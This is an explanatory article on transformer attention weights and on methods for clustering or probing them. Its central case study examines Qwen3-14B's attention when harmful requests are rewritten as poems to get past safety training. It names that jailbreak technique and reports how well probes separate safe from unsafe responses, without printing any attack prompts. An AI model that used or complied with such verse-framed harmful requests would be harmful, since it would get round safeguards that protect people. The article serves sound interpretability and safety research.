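# Clustering attention patterns to interpret how transformers process generated text

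## What attention weights record while a model writes

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. For each word it processes, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much that word and each earlier one contribute to the result. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can save these weights, and researchers who study how transformers work internally use them as a record of which parts of a prompt the model used to produce its answer.

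Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their plots of the attention weights showed that individual attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weights, had clearly learned different tasks, and that many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. Clustering groups similar items, so researchers can use it to look for such patterns systematically, across more weights than anyone could inspect by eye.

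### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A lookup table supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This list had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In most current models, each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. All layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

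The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to three or four times as many dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and reduces the result to the original size. Only the attention blocks pass information between tokens, so if a verb's vector contains information about its subject, an attention head in some layer moved it there. The attention weights are therefore worth recording, though researchers dispute how far they explain a model's output. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule uses these scores to pick the next token.

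Each attention block contains several heads, eight in the original transformer and 40 in some current models. A head produces only one distribution of weight for each token. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, explains that a token may need information from several other tokens for different reasons. A pronoun might need both the noun it refers to and the verb it belongs with. The heads in a layer work independently, and Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream.

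### The attention formula

Every head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the attending token with the key of each token that it may attend to. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the output. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

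Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials over the row. Most modern architectures still use this form.

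Models that generate text use a mask to prevent each token from attending to later ones. Before the softmax, the network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so their attention weights become zero.

Take the three tokens "Time", "flies" and "fast", and an invented head with d = 4, so that √d = 2. Let the query of "fast" be (2, 1, 0, 0), and let the keys of the three tokens be (1, 2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 2). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and division by 2 leaves 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for "fast" is then 0.67 times the value of "Time", plus 0.24 times the value of "flies", plus 0.09 times its own value. With invented scores for the second token as well, the attention map of this head looks like this:

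| Attending token | Time | flies | fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| flies | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| fast | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The zeros come from the mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is the same in every head, whatever the text.

The softmax divides each exponential by the total for its row, so the weights in a row sum to 1 and each weight is a share of that total. The weight on "flies" can fall because its own key matches less well or because another key in the row matches better, and it is impossible to tell which from the weight alone. Raw weights from short and long prompts are also hard to compare, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of 20 tokens a weight of 0.05 but each of 200 tokens a weight of 0.005.

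Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without the division, the scores 4, 2 and 0 would have given weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the effect is far larger in a real head. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two entries also has variance 1, and a sum of d such products has variance d; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the short proof. The original transformer had d = 64, so its unscaled scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. After the division, the gap is 1 and the ratio is 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large unscaled scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals from which a network learns, are extremely small.

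The formula also shows that the weights don't record what information a head moves. They come from the queries and keys, which determine which tokens the head draws from. What it carries over depends on the values and the matrix that projects the head's result back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations. A head can therefore put a weight of 0.67 on a token and still move almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero.

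### One new row at each step

A model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the sequence and running again. Sebastian Raschka's tutorial page *kv cache* traces this process for the prompt "Time flies". In the first pass, the model processes both tokens and stores their keys and values at every layer. It then computes the scores for the next token from the vector at "flies". If the selection rule picks "fast", the input to the second pass is "fast" alone. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for it, and each head compares the new query with the two stored keys and the new one. This produces a single row of weights, the third row of the table above.

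The stored keys and values stay valid because the mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so a new token cannot change the vectors of the tokens before it. *Caching*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used Transformers software, adds that predicting the next token requires only the newest token's query. The old queries have already produced their rows. In general, the software computes a block of weights with one row for each new token and one column for each stored or new token. With one new token, each head in each layer produces one row, which is one entry longer than the row before.

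Each row of attention weights belongs to one token but leads to the choice of the next. The row for "flies" leads to the choice of "fast", and the row for "fast" leads to the choice of the token after it. The first generation step differs because the model processes the whole prompt and computes a full map for it, but only the last row belongs to the position that yields the first new token. A researcher who matches rows with the words of a response has to decide whether each row stands for the token it belongs to or the one that follows.

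Many current models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. The record of attention weights stays the same size, because each head still has its own query and produces its own row of weights.

Hugging Face returns the attention weights as a nested list. It has one element for each generated token, and each element contains one array per layer, with the weights for all heads. Users don't normally see these arrays. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that the basic implementation of attention holds the full matrix of weights in memory, which slows generation, and that faster implementations reorganise the calculation to reduce memory traffic. Some of these process the matrix in small blocks and never hold all of it at once, so a researcher who wants the weights generally has to use the slower, basic implementation.

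### Why the record needs reduction

Suppose a model with 40 layers of 40 heads each generates 50 tokens from a 175-token prompt. Its rows grow from 175 to 224 positions, with an average of about 200, so the record for this one prompt holds about 40 × 40 × 50 × 200 = 16 million numbers.

The counts of layers, heads and steps come from *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded the attention of Qwen3-14B, a language model that anyone can download, to find out why harmful requests rewritten as poems so often get past a model's safety training. They stopped each response at 50 tokens to avoid running out of memory, but still collected about 600 gigabytes of data, or roughly a quarter of a gigabyte for each of the 2,397 prompts in their main dataset.

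Comparing the records is harder than finding disk space for them. Prompts differ in length, so their records differ in size, and the positions do not correspond. The 37th token may be a comma in one prompt and the key noun in another. To measure how similar two records are, a researcher needs lists of the same length whose corresponding entries mean the same thing. Researchers usually produce these by averaging the weights, or taking their maximum, over heads, steps, layers and kinds of token to get a short feature vector. Each of these operations discards information. For example, a steady weight of 0.1 over 17 steps can have the same average as a brief spike.

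An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention in many heads and layers regardless of its meaning. Sun and colleagues link sinks to extreme internal values that arise in a model's early layers. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the weight on a sink leaves less for the other tokens. Two heads that both put 0.9 on the first token can therefore look nearly identical even if they divide the remaining 0.1 quite differently.

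### Clustering, and what there is to cluster

Clustering starts with a list of numbers for each item and a way to measure the distance between two lists. An algorithm then groups the items, without predefined categories, so that members of a group are close to one another and, where possible, far from members of other groups.

To train a classifier, by contrast, a researcher labels every example, for instance as "refused" or "answered", and an algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the label from the numbers. The researcher then tests the rule by measuring how often it is right about examples that were not used in training. A probe is a simple classifier trained on data from inside a model.

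Classification and clustering can produce quite different results from the same data. Suppose half of 200 responses are refusals. A classifier trained to detect them might use only a slightly higher weight on verbs in one group of layers. A clustering algorithm isn't trained on the labels, so it doesn't single out that feature. If the prompts differ mainly in their punctuation, the distances between the vectors will reflect punctuation, and each cluster will contain both refusals and answers. Both results would be correct, because attention can carry information about a label even when the responses don't fall into natural groups that match it. Clustering also has no correct answer to check its results against. Many algorithms take the number of groups as a setting, and will return four groups when set to four even if the data have none.

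What a group means depends on what the items are. Work on attention clusters four kinds of item, and for a model with 40 layers of 40 heads and a set of 100 prompts their numbers differ widely:

| Item | What one item stands for | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Head | one head, summarised over all the texts | 1,600 |
| Single map | one head on one text | 160,000 |
| Layer | all the heads of one layer, over all the texts | 40 |
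| Whole response | the feature vector for one prompt and its response | 100 |

Heads and maps are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a head attends mostly to the preceding token in ordinary prose and to the matching bracket in computer code. A clustering of heads gives it one averaged profile and places it in one group, which may describe neither pattern well. The same head appears 100 times in a clustering of maps, where its maps for prose and for code can fall into different groups.

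A researcher who clusters heads or layers is making a claim about the model, which should hold up when the prompts change, while one who clusters responses is making a claim about how the model handled those particular inputs. One study may do both. Sorokoletova and colleagues first clustered the 40 layers and then used the layer groups as one dimension of the vector that describes each response, so a poor grouping of the layers would affect all 2,397 vectors.

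## The whole procedure in one published study

In a study published in May 2026, Sorokoletova and colleagues used the attention record of Qwen3-14B to test whether the model's attention differs between a request in prose and the same request in verse, and between safe and unsafe responses. They reduced the record of each response to 72 numbers. A simple classifier using these numbers distinguished prose from verse 98.5% of the time, but safe from unsafe responses only about 66% of the time.

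### The prompts and the model

The main dataset has 2,397 prompts, 1,200 in verse and 1,197 in prose. The requests come from a safety benchmark, and almost every one appears once in each format. This matching keeps the subject constant, so a difference in attention between verse and prose has to come from how the request is worded and laid out. If all the verse prompts were about medicine and all the prose prompts about money, the difference could come from the subject instead.

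Several language models labelled each response as safe (a refusal, for example) or unsafe, and people checked the labels.

Qwen3-14B can work in two modes, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in non-thinking mode, it answers at once. Sorokoletova and colleagues switched thinking off. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software does this by putting an empty block of reasoning at the start of the model's turn, and the model has learned in training to respond directly after such a block. The 50 tokens the researchers recorded are therefore the first 50 tokens of the answer.

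### From 16 million numbers to 72

The record of one response has four dimensions, and the researchers reduced every one of them:

| Dimension | Size in the record | Size after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in each layer | 40 | 1 |
| Generation steps | 50 | 3 phases |
| Layers | 40 | 4 layer groups |
| Attended tokens | varies with the prompt | 6 token categories |

In each layer, they kept only the largest weight that any head gave to a token. The six categories are figurative language, the harmful request itself, the neutral text around it, technical terms, function words and punctuation. Three phases, four layer groups and six categories make 72 combinations, and the feature vector has one entry for each. One entry, for example, describes the attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 during the first phase.

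Each entry means the same thing in all 2,397 vectors, so we can treat the vectors as points in a common space and measure the distances between them. The vectors are also much smaller than the original records. A record of 16 million numbers shrinks by a factor of about 220,000, and the whole dataset becomes a table of 172,584 numbers, small enough for a spreadsheet.

The researchers acknowledge that the vector loses detail. It averages behaviour within each combination of phase, layer group and category, so it hides brief peaks and does not show which head produced a value. Its 72 entries are also spread unevenly over the model, with 18 for each layer group even though one group is a single layer and another contains 33.

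The researchers had found the layer groups beforehand, using a separate calibration set of 20 matched pairs.

### Plotting the responses

A vector of 72 numbers is a point in 72-dimensional space, which is impossible to draw. Principal component analysis replaces the 72 features with 72 new variables, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The new variables are uncorrelated and successively maximise variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot of the first two or three components therefore shows as much of the spread as any two- or three-dimensional plot of the points can.

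The calculation starts from the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Its eigenvectors are the components, and the eigenvalue λ of each component is the variance along it. The share of the variance that the first three components hold is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇₂)

Suppose two invented features, A and B, each have a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 9 and 1. The first component is proportional to A + B and holds 90% of the variance, while the second is proportional to A − B and holds the other 10%.

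The first three components account for 79.4% of the variance in the 2,397 vectors. They would account for only about 4% if the 72 features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, so many of the features must be correlated. The percentage also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so features with large values dominate the first components unless the researcher rescales all the features beforehand.

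In the three-dimensional plot, the verse prompts form a compact cluster. The prose prompts spread over a much larger region, which overlaps the verse cluster. When the researchers coloured the same points by outcome, safe and unsafe responses overlapped heavily along all three components.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because principal component analysis ignores the labels. Suppose that safe and unsafe responses in the two-feature example differed only in A − B. A plot of the first component would show none of that difference, even though it would show 90% of the variance. The researchers' plot leaves out 20.6% of the variance, which could include a small but consistent difference between the outcomes.

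In their abstract, Sorokoletova and colleagues write that they cluster these representations, and that the clustering separates the responses by format but not by safety. But they report running a clustering algorithm only on the layers and, without using attention weights, on the texts of the prompts, which they grouped by topic. They projected the 2,397 vectors, coloured them by label and trained classifiers on them, so the clusters of responses are the groups a reader sees in the plot.

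Other fields also use "clustering" loosely. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, for instance, describes plotting data along the first two or three components "to visualize clustering". A clustering algorithm, by contrast, would have had to assign every response to a group without knowing its format, and the researchers could then have counted how many verse prompts ended up together. The groups might not have matched the colours. Many algorithms have difficulty with a dense group that overlaps a diffuse one, and might have split the prose region into several pieces.

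### The probe for prose or verse

The main probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₇₂x₇₂

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x₁ to x₇₂ are the features of one response, w₁ to w₇₂ are their coefficients, and p is the estimated probability that the prompt was in verse. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives p = 0.88. The probe predicts verse if p is above 0.5.

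Training looks for coefficients that give the correct labels high probabilities. With 72 coefficients to adjust, it can also fit accidents of the training data, so the researchers added an L1 penalty, which makes large coefficients costly. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, part of the documentation for the software library they used, gives the quantity that training minimises. If every response counts equally, it amounts to

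Σᵢ −log(pᵢ) + (1/C) Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of response i. The setting C controls the penalty, and a smaller C means a stronger one.

The L1 penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which the more common L2 penalty, half the square of each coefficient, rarely does. With C = 1, reducing a coefficient from 0.01 to 0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01 but the L2 penalty by only 0.00005. A nearly useless feature can therefore keep a small coefficient under L2, while under L1 it has to improve the fit by more than the penalty on it. In a scikit-learn example that distinguishes images of small digits from images of large ones, L1 set 84% of the coefficients to zero and L2 set 5%, with similar scores of 0.86 and 0.89.

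An L1 penalty thus selects features as well as limiting coefficients, and the probe that distinguishes prose from verse used 39 of its 72 features. The other 33 may still carry information about format, because the penalty often keeps one of two strongly correlated features and drops the other. The projection showed that many of these features are correlated.

The researchers tested the probe by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the responses into five folds, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test fold once. Before each round, they rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that the penalty would apply equally to all of them. They used only the training folds to calculate the rescaling and to choose C from 30 values between 0.0001 and 1,000, so the test fold had no influence on either.

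The researchers kept the prose and verse versions of each request in the same fold. Otherwise, the probe could have been trained on one version and tested on the other. Keeping the versions together means that each test measures whether the rule works for requests the probe was not trained on in either format. Splitting them would not necessarily have raised this probe's score. The two versions have opposite labels, so a probe that had learned to associate a request with its label would tend to misclassify the other version. For a label that both versions often share, such as the safety of the response, splitting them would raise the score.

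The probe reached an accuracy of 0.985 ± 0.006 (standard deviation across the folds), or about 36 errors in 2,397 responses. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.997. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen verse prompt higher than a randomly chosen prose prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Probes often score this high when the texts differ in form. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) probed the same model, also with thinking switched off. It used 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32, a probe identified the kind of reasoning from the internal vector of the last input token with 100% accuracy. Because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, a probe that picked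 up the benchmark's vocabulary or layout would have done just as well.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the vectors whatever a linear model could predict from the task's benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, the level expected from guessing among three kinds. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation, but this step can't establish that. In their dataset, each kind of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, so removing the information about the benchmark also removes the information about the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. Their results do show that probing can't separate a label from its source when the two always coincide.

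Sorokoletova and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because their prompts are matched by subject and format is what they set out to predict. But they interpret the accuracy as evidence that the model recognises poetry, which is a stronger claim than the probe supports. Counting line breaks would probably separate prose from verse well. Part of the difference between the vectors may also come from the number of tokens in each category or the length of the prompt. The probe shows that the difference in format is still detectable after the reduction to 72 numbers, but it can't show whether the model uses that difference.

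### The probes for safe and unsafe responses

For the second question, the researchers trained one probe on the prose responses and another on the verse responses. If one outcome was more common in verse than in prose, a single probe trained on both could have predicted the outcome by detecting the format.

Safe and unsafe outcomes were very unevenly split among the prose responses, so a probe could have scored well by always predicting the more common one. The researchers therefore drew five samples with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses and ran five-fold cross-validation on each, giving 25 test scores. These samples were small, and the scores varied much more than those of the other probes.

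They also trained two classifiers that can represent more complicated rules. A logistic regression adds up the contributions of the features, so it can't express a rule such as "attention to punctuation matters only when attention to the request is low". A support vector classifier with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between the classes, can express rules of this kind. So can a small neural network, in this case one with a hidden layer of 128 units. The accuracies were as follows:

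| What the classifier predicts | Logistic regression | Support vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose or verse, all responses | 0.985 ± 0.006 | 0.993 ± 0.006 | 0.993 ± 0.006 |
| Safe or unsafe, prose only | 0.673 ± 0.087 | 0.601 ± 0.076 | 0.638 ± 0.036 |
| Safe or unsafe, verse only | 0.658 ± 0.035 | 0.654 ± 0.030 | 0.671 ± 0.030 |

Attention carries some information about the outcome. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.709 for prose and 0.722 for verse, so given one safe and one unsafe response to verse prompts, it ranks them correctly about 72% of the time. The more flexible classifiers did no better, which suggests that there is no stronger signal in more complicated combinations of the 72 features.

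Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the computation relevant to safety is not concentrated in attention and probably involves the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream. That may be right, but taking the maximum over the heads in each layer may also have removed a signal that was present in attention. Suppose that three heads in a layer attend strongly to the harmful request whenever the model is about to refuse. If another head in that layer always gives the same tokens a higher weight, the maximum will be the same whether the model refuses or not. All three classifiers use the same 72 numbers, so their results can't show whether the signal was never in the attention weights or was removed by the reduction. The researchers propose examining heads one by one in future work.

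### One model, short answers and no thinking

The study covers a single model. Its researchers expect similar mechanisms in others but did not test this. They call their method model-agnostic, which is true for models that compute a full set of attention weights in every layer.

Some newer models don't use full attention in every layer. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) examines Qwen3.5-4B, a later model from the same family, which uses it only in every fourth layer. Those eight layers have 16 heads each, for a total of 128, compared with 1,600 in Qwen3-14B. The remaining layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size and so doesn't provide the same row of weights over earlier tokens. A researcher could still build a table of phases, layer groups and token categories for such a model, but it would cover only the eight full-attention layers, a quarter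 of the network.

The responses are also only 50 tokens long, or roughly 40 English words. That is enough for most refusals to become apparent, but a response that starts by complying and then backs away could look like full compliance. The study's third phase is still close to the beginning of a normal answer, so "late" attention here doesn't mean attention near the end of a long text.

Longer responses would require a different recording method. *Look at Where You Think* allows its model about 32,000 tokens in thinking mode. If Qwen3-14B wrote that much, its heads would produce about 800 billion weights even without counting the prompt, about 50,000 times the 16 million in the earlier example. Storing that many weights for thousands of prompts would be impractical, so the software would have to reduce each row to categories as soon as the model produced it, then discard the row.

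Turning thinking on but still recording only the first 50 tokens would not help much either. Qwen3-14B reasons before it answers, so those tokens would usually contain only the start of its reasoning. The three phases would then describe a different activity from the one in the published study, and a researcher would have to decide where the reasoning ends and the answer begins before comparing the two sets of vectors entry by entry.

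## Combining heads and dividing the response into phases

Sorokoletova and colleagues built their 72-number vectors by reducing 40 heads per layer to one row of weights and 50 generation steps to three phases. Neither reduction has a standard method. Other researchers average the heads, select some of them or keep them all, and some divide responses at the ends of sentences instead of after a fixed number of tokens. Each option removes some differences between responses, which clustering then can't find.

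### Maximum and mean

If two heads attend to the same three tokens with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), taking the larger weight for each token gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), while taking the mean gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

The averaged row still sums to 1, so each entry is a share of attention. The row of maxima sums to 1.8, so no single head could produce it, and its 0.8 entry is not an 80% share. The total grows as the heads differ more, from 1 if all the rows are identical to 40 if there are 40 heads and each puts all its weight on a different token. Dividing by the total brings the sum back to 1, but then the entry for one token depends on how much the heads differ on the others.

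Averaging the heads hides their specialisation, because two heads that both have the weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) produce the same mean as the two very different heads above.

In a layer with 40 heads, a single unusual head can determine the maximum weight but have little effect on the mean. If 39 heads give a token a weight of 0.02 and one gives it 0.60, the maximum is 0.60 and the mean is about 0.03. If the 39 heads then increase their weight tenfold, to 0.20, the mean rises to 0.21 but the maximum stays at 0.60.

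Sorokoletova and colleagues chose the maximum because it keeps the strongest signal that any head gives to a token, but it also keeps chance spikes. If each head independently has a 5% chance of a spike on a given token, the chance that at least one head spikes is 87% with 40 heads and 56% with 16, the number per layer in the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Maxima from models with different numbers of heads are therefore not directly comparable.

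The order of operations also matters when heads are combined by taking the maximum. If one head gives a token attention of 0.9 and then 0.1 on two successive steps, and another gives it 0.1 and then 0.9, taking the maximum over heads and then averaging over the steps gives 0.9, while the reverse order gives 0.5. The first order, which the verse study used, measures whether some head attended to the token at each step, and the second measures whether any one head attended to it consistently. If heads are averaged instead, the result is 0.5 in either order.

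### Selecting heads

A weighted average lets some heads count for more than others. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find which parts of an image a vision-language model relied on for each word when answering a question about the image. It uses gradients instead of raw attention weights. Each gradient measures how much the chosen word's score would change if an attention weight changed slightly. A head's weight in the average is its largest gradient on any image token minus its largest gradient on any text token, or 0 if the difference is negative.

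They tested this on photographs with known object outlines by comparing the strength of the resulting heatmap inside and outside the outlines. On their logarithmic scale, one model, LLaVA, scored 1.64 without the selection and 3.64 with it. When they scored heads by their average gradient instead of their largest gradient, the result fell to 1.09, worse than with no selection. The average favours large objects such as the sky over small ones such as a tennis ball. The maximum here is taken over the tokens within one head, so the result doesn't support taking the maximum over heads.

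Selecting heads works here because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In a clustering study, it can determine the result in advance. If someone keeps only the heads that attend to the harmful request, the vectors will differ mainly in attention to that request, even if the responses differ more in other ways.

### Keeping every head

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, kept all the heads and reduced each one to a single number. They wanted to detect contextual hallucinations, which are claims in a summary or answer that the supplied text doesn't support. At each step, they calculated for each head

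lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

where C is the mean weight on a token of the supplied context and N is the mean weight on a token the model has already generated. If 100 context tokens receive 0.6 in total and 20 generated tokens receive 0.4, C is 0.006, N is 0.02 and the ratio is 0.23. The context has most of the attention, but each generated token gets more than three times as much as each context token.

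The researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model with 1,024 heads, so each step yields 1,024 ratios. They averaged each head's ratio over a span of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the span was accurate. The data came from the model's responses to 1,000 summarisation tasks and 2,655 questions. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and its judgements agreed with human ones 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

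A classifier trained on the questions and tested on the summaries had an AUC of 0.853, against 0.836 for one that used the model's internal vectors at layer 28. In the opposite direction, the internal vectors did slightly better, with 0.847 against 0.820. The lookback ratios thus held about as much usable information as a much richer record. The researchers then retrained the classifier on subsets of the heads, which they chose by their coefficients in the full classifier:

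| Heads used | Questions to summaries (AUC) | Summaries to questions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| 100 with the largest coefficients, of either sign | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| 10 with the largest coefficients, of either sign | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| 100 with the most positive coefficients | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 100 with the most negative coefficients | 0.744 | 0.730 |

More attention to the context raises the estimated chance that the text is accurate for heads with positive coefficients and lowers it for heads with negative ones. Chuang and colleagues suggest that positive heads tie the response to its source and negative heads keep it consistent with itself. The signs are weak evidence for that, because coefficients of correlated features can switch sign, but the classifier clearly did better with both kinds of head than with either alone. The opposite signs are a serious problem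 for averaging the ratio across heads. If the ratio rises by 0.2 in a negative head and falls by 0.2 in a positive one, both changes point to a hallucination, but the average stays the same.

Keeping all 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B, with three phases and six token categories, would give 28,800 features, or 12 for each of the 2,397 responses. A regression with an L1 penalty can discard most of these features, but a clustering algorithm that measures distances over all of them can't, so hundreds of uninformative heads could obscure a few informative ones.

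Heads also have no counterparts in other models. To apply their classifier to Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads, Chuang and colleagues first had to fit a regression that estimated the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. The classifier then had an AUC of 0.735 on summaries, compared with 0.840 for one trained directly on the larger model.

### One comparison of pooling methods

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, compared three ways of combining heads on the same data. They started from RAUQ, an existing method for estimating how uncertain a model is about its response. It relies on the observation that, in a few heads, attention to the immediately preceding token tends to drop when the model is about to make a mistake. RAUQ picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the preceding token and updates a confidence score at every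 step:

cₜ = αpₜ + (1 − α)aₜcₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it chose, aₜ is the attention weight from the selected head, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A low attention weight therefore carries over less of the previous step's confidence.

Hajji and colleagues replaced the selected head with the mean of all heads or with attention rollout. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the matrices from the first layer upwards. This estimates how attention passes through several layers, but it is harder to use for finding layer groups because each layer's value also includes all the layers below it.

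They tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on several question-answering datasets. The table gives the AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones:

| Model and data | Selected head | Mean | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all datasets | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all datasets | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all datasets | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, passages that contradict themselves | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.685 |

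Choosing between the mean and the selected head made little difference overall. Across all datasets combined, the mean beat the selected head in five of the six models, but always by less than 0.01. The selected head did better on the passages that contradict themselves.

This is only weak evidence about clustering. Each score combines attention with the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Those probabilities are the same for all three methods, so they could hide larger differences in the attention itself. The researchers also set α to maximise the AUC on some of the same benchmarks they report. They didn't test taking the maximum over heads, so we can't tell from their results whether it was a good choice for the verse study.

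For clustering responses, the mean across heads is the safer starting point because its entries are still shares of attention. Repeating the clustering with the maximum shows whether the groups depend on that choice. If a few heads are likely to matter, keeping heads separate in a small number of layers makes more sense than using the mean or the maximum.

### Equal phases

Sorokoletova and colleagues divide the 50 steps into three phases: steps 0–16, 17–33 and 34–49. The boundaries are the same in every response, require no judgement about the text and can't be adjusted afterwards to improve the result.

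But the same step can have different roles in different responses. By step 16, a short refusal may be nearly complete, while a long answer is still in its introduction. Cutting each response into thirds doesn't solve this. The first third of a 30-token refusal is 10 tokens long, while the first third of a 900-token answer is 300, so the two "early" phases would cover very different amounts of text.

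Fixed cuts can also separate similar responses. A burst of attention at step 16 counts towards the first phase, but it would count towards the second if it came one step later. Overlapping phases reduce this effect but count some steps twice. They don't help with brief events. If attention to the preceding token drops from 0.5 to 0.1 for one step, as it might before a mistake, the average over 17 steps falls by only 0.024.

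Steps within a phase can also have different weights. Bousselham and colleagues weighted each generated word by how much more it depended on the image than on the text, which largely removed filler such as "as well as". In a test on LLaVA, the share of the heatmap that fell in the right regions rose from 45% to 92.5%. The test was fairly easy, since the researchers built the answers from fixed filler phrases and object names.

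### Cuts at sentence boundaries

Sentences are a natural unit for dividing the long texts that reasoning models write before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 such texts by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The texts averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

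For each head, the researchers averaged the attention weights between every two sentences over all their token pairs. This reduced the map from about 17.7 million cells to about 20,800. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out pairs of sentences fewer than four apart. In some heads, a few sentences received far more attention than the rest. They identified these heads by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the others, and called them receiver heads.

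The heads' kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half, so the pattern depends partly on the heads and not just on the texts. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend most to the same sentences. Their scores correlated at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement isn't specific to these receiver heads.

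GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight functions, such as planning, recalling facts and computing. Receiver heads paid the most attention to sentences used for planning, expressing uncertainty or checking earlier work, and little to computations. To test whether these heads affected accuracy, Bogdan and colleagues disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Disabling the heads with the highest kurtosis reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling mostly random heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads disabled, the two conditions differed by only four percentage points.

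Responses have different numbers of sentences, so cutting at sentence boundaries doesn't by itself produce vectors of equal length. A researcher could use the functions as phases, so that one feature describes attention while the model plans and another while it computes. But some phases would be small or missing, since only 2.4% of the sentences set up the problem and 0.7% stated the final answer. The phases would also depend on another model's labels. This method would hardly have worked for the verse study, because sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' texts averaged 29 tokens, and at that length a 50-token response might contain fewer than two.

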